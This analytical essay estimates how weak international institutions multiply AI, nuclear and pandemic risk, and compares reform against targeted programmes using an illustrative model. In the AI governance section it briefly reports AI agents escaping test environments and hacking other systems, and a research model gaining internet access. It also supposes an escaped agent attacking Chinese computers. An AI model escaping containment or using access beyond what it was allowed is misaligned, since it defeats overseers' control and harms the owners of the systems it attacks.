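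Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews are good evidence of how companies try to shape policy, but they do not establish how much any rule changed as a result.

A better test would look at timing, as Kuziemko and Werker did for the Security Council. In November 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the most general AI models should regulate themselves. France and Germany had recently gained promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The timing fits capture, but it also fits a sincere belief that strict rules would hurt European industry. The final law kept binding duties for these developers,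 so any capture was incomplete.

Companies also control much of what regulators know. According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers at the think tank Chatham House argue that global coordination can make little progress while private firms hold the data on what models can do. Even an honest, well-funded regulator learns little if it has to rely on what a company chooses to show it.

Regulatory capture could lower one risk while raising another. Suppose the largest companies persuaded governments to require a licence that only two of five could afford. In the race model, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. But the licence would also leave two companies with enormous power. An assessor should count the first effect under AI catastrophe and the second under global tyranny.

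Leading states can also dominate the rules. The United States and China could agree on limits that mainly preserve their lead over everyone else. Other countries have had uneven access to negotiations so far. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its treaty on AI. Five were Latin American, the other six were rich, and none was from Africa or South Asia. This is a reason to doubt that the treaty represents the world, but it does not prove that anyone captured it.

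### How AI changes institutions

Some arrows in the model run from AI back to governance, because progress in AI could weaken governance. Chatham House reports that many middle powers no longer want strict rules because they worry about losing access to the best AI systems. This pressure should grow as those systems become more valuable.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a more radical argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though it is still mostly a prediction. Like Hadshar, they argue that people could lose much of their influence if AI replaces their work, and they apply this to consumer boycotts and elections as well as strikes. International institutions depend on governments, and governments, at least in democracies, answer to their citizens, so these institutions could decay even if no company or state set out to weaken them.

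AI could also help institutions, for example by reading far more incident reports than human inspectors could. A serious accident might strengthen institutions too. The Chatham House researchers think that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where institutions already exist to build on.

An assessor can represent these effects by giving each variable a date, as for other crises, but even yearly time steps are probably too long for AI.

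### International AI governance in late 2026

The 0-to-3 scale that worked for biological weapons can also describe the world's arrangements for advanced AI in December 2026:

| Function | Global arrangements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A UN scientific panel and several public testing institutes, but companies hold most of the data | 2 |
| Setting rules | Voluntary codes and a Council of Europe treaty; binding duties for developers vary from place to place | 1 |
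| Verifying | No international inspections | 0 |
| Enforcing | The EU can fine developers that operate there; nobody can act worldwide | 1 |
| Responding to emergencies | A planned channel between the United States and China; few countries share reports of near misses | 1 |

The Biological Weapons Convention has a strong rule that nobody checks. AI does not yet have the strong rule.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and a regular dialogue in which governments discuss AI. The panel has 40 members and summarises evidence without prescribing policy. Neither can require a government or a company to do anything, and both deal only with civilian AI.

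China and the United States matter most for verification because their companies build most of the leading systems. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Two months later Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this.

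An incident channel would act on the third chain in the graph and could help even if rivalry continued. It would do little about the first two chains, because neither government has offered to let the other inspect its companies.

The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. It can also fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents got out of the companies' test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law may not apply to some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

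Experts disagree about whether European rules make AI safer elsewhere. Christoph (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, expects developers to sell the same model everywhere but give only Europeans the full safety paperwork, which costs little once the model exists. Iradukunda (2025) expected the EU's code of practice to become a global baseline for the developers that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The effect probably depends on the rule. Developers can provide a required report only in Europe, but removing a dangerous ability from a model is much more likely to benefit everyone who uses it.

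Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were legally binding, and none outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Bans on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as bans on what an AI system can do. Bans on uses are reasonable for fraud, where courts can punish the offender and compensate the victim. They are much less useful against a catastrophe, because enforcement begins after the harm.

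The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had set up suitable institutions but were weaker at testing AI and checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The contributors include people from AI companies such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, who might be expected to describe regulation generously, so these criticisms are fairly credible. The assessment leaves out military AI, where readiness could be worse.

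Without stronger rules, some companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well an AI's goals match what people intend).

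Both pauses could make those companies' own systems safer, and they show that competition does not rule out all caution. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days. In the race model, a company can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind, but in a close race that lead is small, so a company acting alone might not pause for much longer.

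### A multiplier for AI

None of this evidence measures how much global institutions change the risk from AI. The race model uses invented values and gives multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5 for a safety rule. The expert ratings suggest about 1.8 for all kinds of precautions together. A realist could defend a multiplier of 1 by arguing that the leading states would never accept a rule that constrained them.

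The choice matters more for AI than for the other hazards in the invented example, because AI is the largest of them. The total risk in the example is 14.3% under sound institutions. Under poor governance, it is 19.2% if the multiplier for AI is 1 and 29.7% if it is 2.5. Poor governance therefore adds from 4.8 to 15.4 percentage points, even if the assessor is certain about every other number.

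## Setting priorities under each framing

Someone deciding where to spend money needs to know how much risk the money would remove. The best choice can stay the same across most of the range for the effect of poor governance, 4.8 to 15.4 percentage points, even though that range looks too wide to act on.

### Two rules for allocating effort

Tractability is the share of a problem that a given amount of effort would solve. If poor governance is a standalone risk, it deserves effort in proportion to

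probability × harm × tractability

If it is a multiplier, it deserves effort in proportion to

harm added across all hazards × tractability

Poor governance kills nobody directly in the example, so its correct standalone entry would be zero. It would therefore get no money under the standalone rule. The multiplier rule credits it with all 8.35 points it adds to the other hazards.

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the Principle of Proportionality to turn such figures into budgets. When nobody knows which risks are more tractable, he thinks the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. In the example, AI contributes 10.5 points, governance 8.4, nuclear war 6.7 and pandemics 3.6, so governance would get about 29% of the world's budget, compared with nothing under the standalone rule.

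*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord does not justify the principle, and that his apparent source, an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, states it only as a conjecture. The principle holds if every doubling of spending removes the same fraction of each risk. The next dollar then achieves most where the risk is largest relative to current spending, so the best budget keeps the ratio of risk to spending equal across all risks.

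But this assumption is hard to believe for governance, because funders who can hire laboratory inspectors still can't persuade a permanent member of the Security Council to give up its veto. Tractability also differs between hazards. The same critique suggests that biological risks are easier to reduce than AI risks, because scientists understand them better and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation.

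### Reform compared with AI safety

Suppose that the world has poor governance, and that a donor can pay for one of two programmes at the same cost. One would reform international institutions, and would lower the chance of poor governance from 100% to 90%. Total risk would then fall by a tenth of 8.35 points:

0.1 × 8.35 = 0.84 points

The other would make AI safer, and would cut the 12% risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. Preventing an AI catastrophe lowers the total only in centuries without a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the fall is

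0.1 × 12 × 0.92 × 0.955 = 1.05 points

The AI programme is better, although reform would help with all three hazards. Reform can reduce only the four points of AI risk that poor governance causes, while the AI programme can reduce all 12. The programmes would be equally good if the AI programme cut AI risk by about 8% instead of 10%.

A multiplier therefore does not automatically come first. These are the results under other assumptions:

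| Assumptions | Ten-point cut in the chance of poor governance | AI risk cut by a tenth | Cut in AI risk that would match reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.84 points | 1.05 points | 7.9% |
| Multiplier for AI is 1 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 6.9% |
| Multiplier for AI is 2.5 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 8.8% |
| AI risk is half as large | 0.68 | 0.53 | 12.9% |
| Cautious multipliers for all three | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.8% |

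The multiplier for AI hardly affects the choice, because a larger multiplier makes both programmes more valuable. The size of the AI risk matters more, and if it is half as large, reform becomes the better choice.

The last row uses multipliers closer to the evidence, with 1.25 for nuclear war, 1.15 for pandemics and 1 for AI. At these values, an AI programme would match reform by cutting AI risk by only 1.8%. An assessor who trusts only measured effects should therefore rank governance low, while one who thinks the largest effects are the hardest to measure can reasonably rank it much higher.

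The most important assumption is the ten-point cut in the chance of poor governance. If the same money lowered that chance by only one point, the AI programme could match it by cutting AI risk by 0.8%. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much a reform campaign changes the quality of institutions, and nobody knows whether an AI safety programme of the same size would remove a tenth of the risk. An assessor would probably learn more from studying what past programmes achieved than from refining the multipliers.

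The AI programme also works as insurance against failed reform, because it removes 1.05 points if governance stays poor but only 0.74 if institutions become sound.

80,000 Hours makes a similar comparison for war between great powers. Its guide lists five ways such a war could lead to an existential catastrophe, so reducing tension could lower five risks at once. But its author guesses that lowering the chance of war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. By that estimate, the same effort would do about half as much good if spent on preventing war, so 80,000 Hours advises most people to work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective at preventing war.

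The author calls this a very rough calculation, and it probably overstates the benefit of the broad approach. Halving the chance of war would not halve the risk from AI, because AI could cause a catastrophe in peacetime. And if AI is by far the largest of the five risks, reducing the other four as well adds less than their number suggests.

### General reform or an institution for each hazard

People who want better governance also have to choose between reforming bodies that deal with many dangers and building an institution for one hazard. In the example, making institutions sound for AI alone would lower total risk by 3.5 points, compared with 3.4 for nuclear war alone and 1.2 for pandemics alone. Making them sound for every hazard would lower it by 8.4 points, 2.4 times as much as for AI alone. A campaign for AI institutions is therefore the better choice if, for the same effort, it is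 more than 2.4 times as likely to succeed as a campaign for general reform.

Real proposals differ by much more than that:

| Proposal | Reach | Speed | Main cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council reform | In principle, any threat to peace | No agreed model after 17 years of talks | Concessions from powerful states | Low |
| More core funding for WHO | All epidemic diseases | A few years | Higher contributions from members | Moderate |
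| Inspectors for biological weapons | One class of weapon | Years of negotiation | Perhaps tens of millions of euros a year, and access to laboratories | Low at present |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Accidents and misunderstandings involving two states | Months | Very little money | High for creating it, unknown for its use in a crisis |

Governments have been negotiating Security Council reform in the General Assembly since 2009. In July 2026 the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session, a step that IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) calls an "annual ritual". India's ambassador complained that 17 rounds had produced no concrete outcome and asked for a deadline (Pandey, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, rejects "artificial timelines" and opposes negotiating over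 a draft text before the parties reach a consensus (Global Times, *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries*, 2026).

The rules for amending the UN Charter make success even less likely. Two thirds of the General Assembly must approve an amendment, and two thirds of member states must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A Russian deputy foreign minister explained these rules in 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄外交部：联合国安理会改革问题将于12月谈判中讨论* (2026) and said no proposal yet had broad support.

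Reform is possible, however. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15. Only one of the five permanent members voted in favour, yet all five had ratified the change by 1965. The amendment left their vetoes intact, which probably helped.

Even a successful reform might do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because the current talks are largely about who sits on the Council. India wants more permanent and elected seats, while Russia supports new seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America but none for Western countries. A larger Council with the same vetoes would score no higher for enforcement on the 0-to-3 scale. More governments might accept its decisions as fair, but it might also make fewer decisions.

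Lopez-Claros and Miller of the Global Governance Forum, which campaigns for UN reform, want a conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council could call one, so no single state could block it, but the permanent members could still refuse to ratify the result. In their January 2026 review of the Global Challenges Foundation's risk report, they argue that technical capacity cannot make up for a lack of trusted global institutions. They have a point about inspections, which states will accept only if they trust the inspectors. But the chemical weapons inspectorate earned enough trust to do its work without a new Charter.

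Core funding for WHO falls between the two approaches, since it would help with every epidemic but not with war or AI. Members have already agreed to pay more, but the American withdrawal shows that one government can quickly undo such progress.

The AI channel moved much faster. In September 2026, the White House and China's State Council published almost identical descriptions of the channel within a day of each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

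An incident from the Cuban missile crisis shows what such a channel is for. On 27 October 1962, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by. Soviet fighters chased him, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect him. As 80,000 Hours recounts, Nikita Khrushchev asked John F. Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers could create similar confusion, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

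A channel helps only if someone answers, though. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

A narrow measure can beat a broad one, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that misunderstandings between the United States and China account for a twentieth of AI risk, and that the channel would prevent a fifth of them. It would then cut AI risk by 1%, and total risk by about 0.1 points. Now suppose that a campaign to reform the Security Council has a 2% chance of success, and that success would lower the chance of poor governance by 25 points. The campaign's expected cut in total risk is only 0.04 points, and it would almost certainly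 cost more than the channel.

The cost of narrow work varies widely. Longview, which advises donors, estimated that it would cost $1.5 billion to increase funding for safe AI tenfold, $6 billion to quadruple philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction permanently, and $297 billion to prevent the next pandemic. These estimates are several years old and don't measure how much risk the money would remove. But they suggest that an assessor who compares "AI safety" with "pandemic prevention" without stating the cost may be comparing programmes whose budgets differ by a factor of about 200.

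### A few actors create most of the danger

General reform is meant to improve the behaviour of about 190 states, but *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) argues that a few powerful institutions create most global risk. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the European Union have produced more than half of all carbon emissions to date, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

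FJehn contrasts these institutions with terrorists and lone fanatics, who feature heavily in writing on existential risk. One literature review found no group with both the desire and the direct means to destroy humanity. A model of biological attacks by Sandberg and Nelson helps explain why. An attacker must complete a series of difficult steps, such as developing a weapon, testing it and avoiding capture, and groups with few resources usually fail at one of them. There are far fewer powerful actors, but each is much more likely to complete every step.

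This concentration is a good reason to prefer agreements among a few states. A treaty between two governments can cover nearly all nuclear warheads, while most of the effort behind a reform that needs more than 120 ratifications goes into seeking ratification from states that have none. Some useful reforms need no treaty. FJehn notes that an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, which Congress could try to change by law.

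FJehn's own remedy is broader: more accountability, more democracy and less concentrated power. The evidence for it is thinner. It includes interviews with 16 people working on policy in Britain, the United States and Europe, who thought they could influence decisions but found governments short-sighted and slow to prepare. The interviews can help identify obstacles, but not how much risk accountability would remove. Spreading power would probably make the world safer if it gave more people a say over nuclear weapons, but not if it gave more countries the weapons themselves.

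The dangerous technology an actor owns is also an imperfect measure of the risk it creates. FJehn suggests that the American military could be the largest single contributor to global risk, because of its nuclear arsenal, emissions and autonomous weapons. But if American security guarantees have persuaded allies such as Japan not to build their own nuclear weapons, that reduces the military's net contribution.

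### Broad and targeted work

The choice between general reform and separate institutions is part of an older debate. In *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) asked whether people should prepare for specific challenges or improve humanity's ability to deal with whatever comes.

The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several versions of a historical argument for broad work. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil to prevent the end of the world, but who would have done more good by contributing to science or economic growth. Brian Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 could not have guessed which specific problems would matter today, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions would.

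Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. We now know what a nuclear weapon is, so targeted work has a much better chance of succeeding than it had in 1500. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding, which makes the next dollar more valuable in targeted work.

Ord's reply is convincing for dangers that already exist, but weaker for those that nobody has foreseen. The funding ratio should also be read with caution, because broad work covers many different things, and the global institutions that matter most for catastrophes may get very little of the money. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people in the US government, think tanks and universities work on the issues most relevant to great-power war, compared with an earlier estimate, surely now out of date, of 400 people working on existential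 risks from AI. Counting people or dollars also ignores what they achieve. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* points out that two pandemic projects could each cost $1 million and have very different effects.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare general capacity to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps with both gusts of wind and stumbles. They want to improve how groups share information and make decisions. In experiments, small groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 43% of the differences in performance. This is decent evidence that group ability is general, but the groups in these experiments had a shared goal, which rival governments often lack.

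*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) provides a more practical test, using a budget model for the state of Iowa. The model includes 16 hazards, from floods to cyberattacks, and 52 projects, each of which would lower the probability or cost of at least one hazard. Akbari and MacKenzie assumed that the four projects covering every hazard were half as effective at reducing losses as more specific projects with the same grade. With a budget of $600,000, the model still selected two of these four, which offered training and planning tools to communities, along with two cheap flood measures.

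The four general projects did well partly because they were the only ones on the list that reduced human disease, which accounts for about 88% of the expected losses. A good vaccination project might have done better, had the list included one. General measures are therefore most attractive when the largest hazard has no specific measure. This is partly true of AI today, but the lack of a specific measure is also a reason to build an institution for AI.

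Returns also diminish quickly in the model. The first $1 million lowers expected losses from $7.6 billion to $5.0 billion, while the second lowers them only to $4.6 billion. This favours a mixture of broad and targeted projects over spending everything on whichever ranks first. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Akbari and MacKenzie chose arbitrary numbers to represent the state's letter grades, but most of the selected projects stayed the same when they tried other numbers.

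### Objections to treating governance as a multiplier

One objection to the multiplier framing is that anyone can invent a risk factor as large as all the risks together, such as "people do not take catastrophes seriously enough", without learning what to do about it. In reply, *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares war between great powers to tobacco, which contributes to many diseases. Governments have reduced smoking with taxes and bans, so a factor can have many effects and still be a practical target. But smoking is one specific behaviour, while "poor governance" is closer to "unhealthy living". The reply works for governance only if an assessor names a particular institution, the function it performs badly and the change that would improve it.

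A multiplier may also have no budget and nobody responsible for it. A comment on *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* observes that people who work on biological risks treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while people who try to prevent nuclear war treat bioterrorism as one. Listing governance as a hazard would not solve this, because it would not assign anyone to work on it. It would be better to fund the institutions each hazard needs from that hazard's budget, and to have one office look for functions that no budget covers.

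A standalone entry for poor governance leads to bad priorities when circumstances change if the model behind it is wrong. In the example, if the risk from AI disappeared, sound institutions would remove only 5.3 points of risk, but a fixed entry would stay at 8.4. Some people would keep the entry anyway because it attracts attention. It may well do so, but assessors can also attract attention by publishing "risk that better institutions would remove" on a separate line and leaving it out of the total.

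The most serious objection is that reform can backfire. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a hypothetical world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but locks in authoritarian control, which makes the future 5% less valuable. This government would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of what it could be to 95%. An assessor who counted only existential catastrophes would still approve of it, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues more generally that looking only at existential risk can lead to harmful decisions.

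In the example, a reform that lowered the chance of poor governance by ten percentage points would do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of global tyranny by more than about 1.1 points. An incident channel would raise the chance of tyranny by far less than that, but a much stronger Security Council might raise it that much if one state or bloc captured it.

Smaller reforms can backfire in other ways. 80,000 Hours notes that experts disagree even about when deterrence works, and that large nuclear arsenals may make major wars less likely but smaller ones more likely. This favours reversible reforms, tested on a small scale where possible.

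### Questions to ask about someone else's assessment

- What quality of institutions do the estimates for each hazard already assume? Without an answer, nobody can rule out double counting.
- Could two people score the institutions separately, without knowing how any crisis turned out, and get similar results?
- Does each hazard have its own multiplier, with a reason for its size? A single multiplier for everything is usually a guess.
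- Does the assessment separate weak institutions from tyranny, or give both one score?
- Is the proposed improvement a specific reform with a cost and a chance of success, or the difference between today's world and an ideal one?
- How does that reform compare with spending the same money directly on the largest hazard?
- Which number would reverse the ranking if it changed within its plausible range, and what evidence supports it?
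- What harm could the reform do, and who could reverse it?
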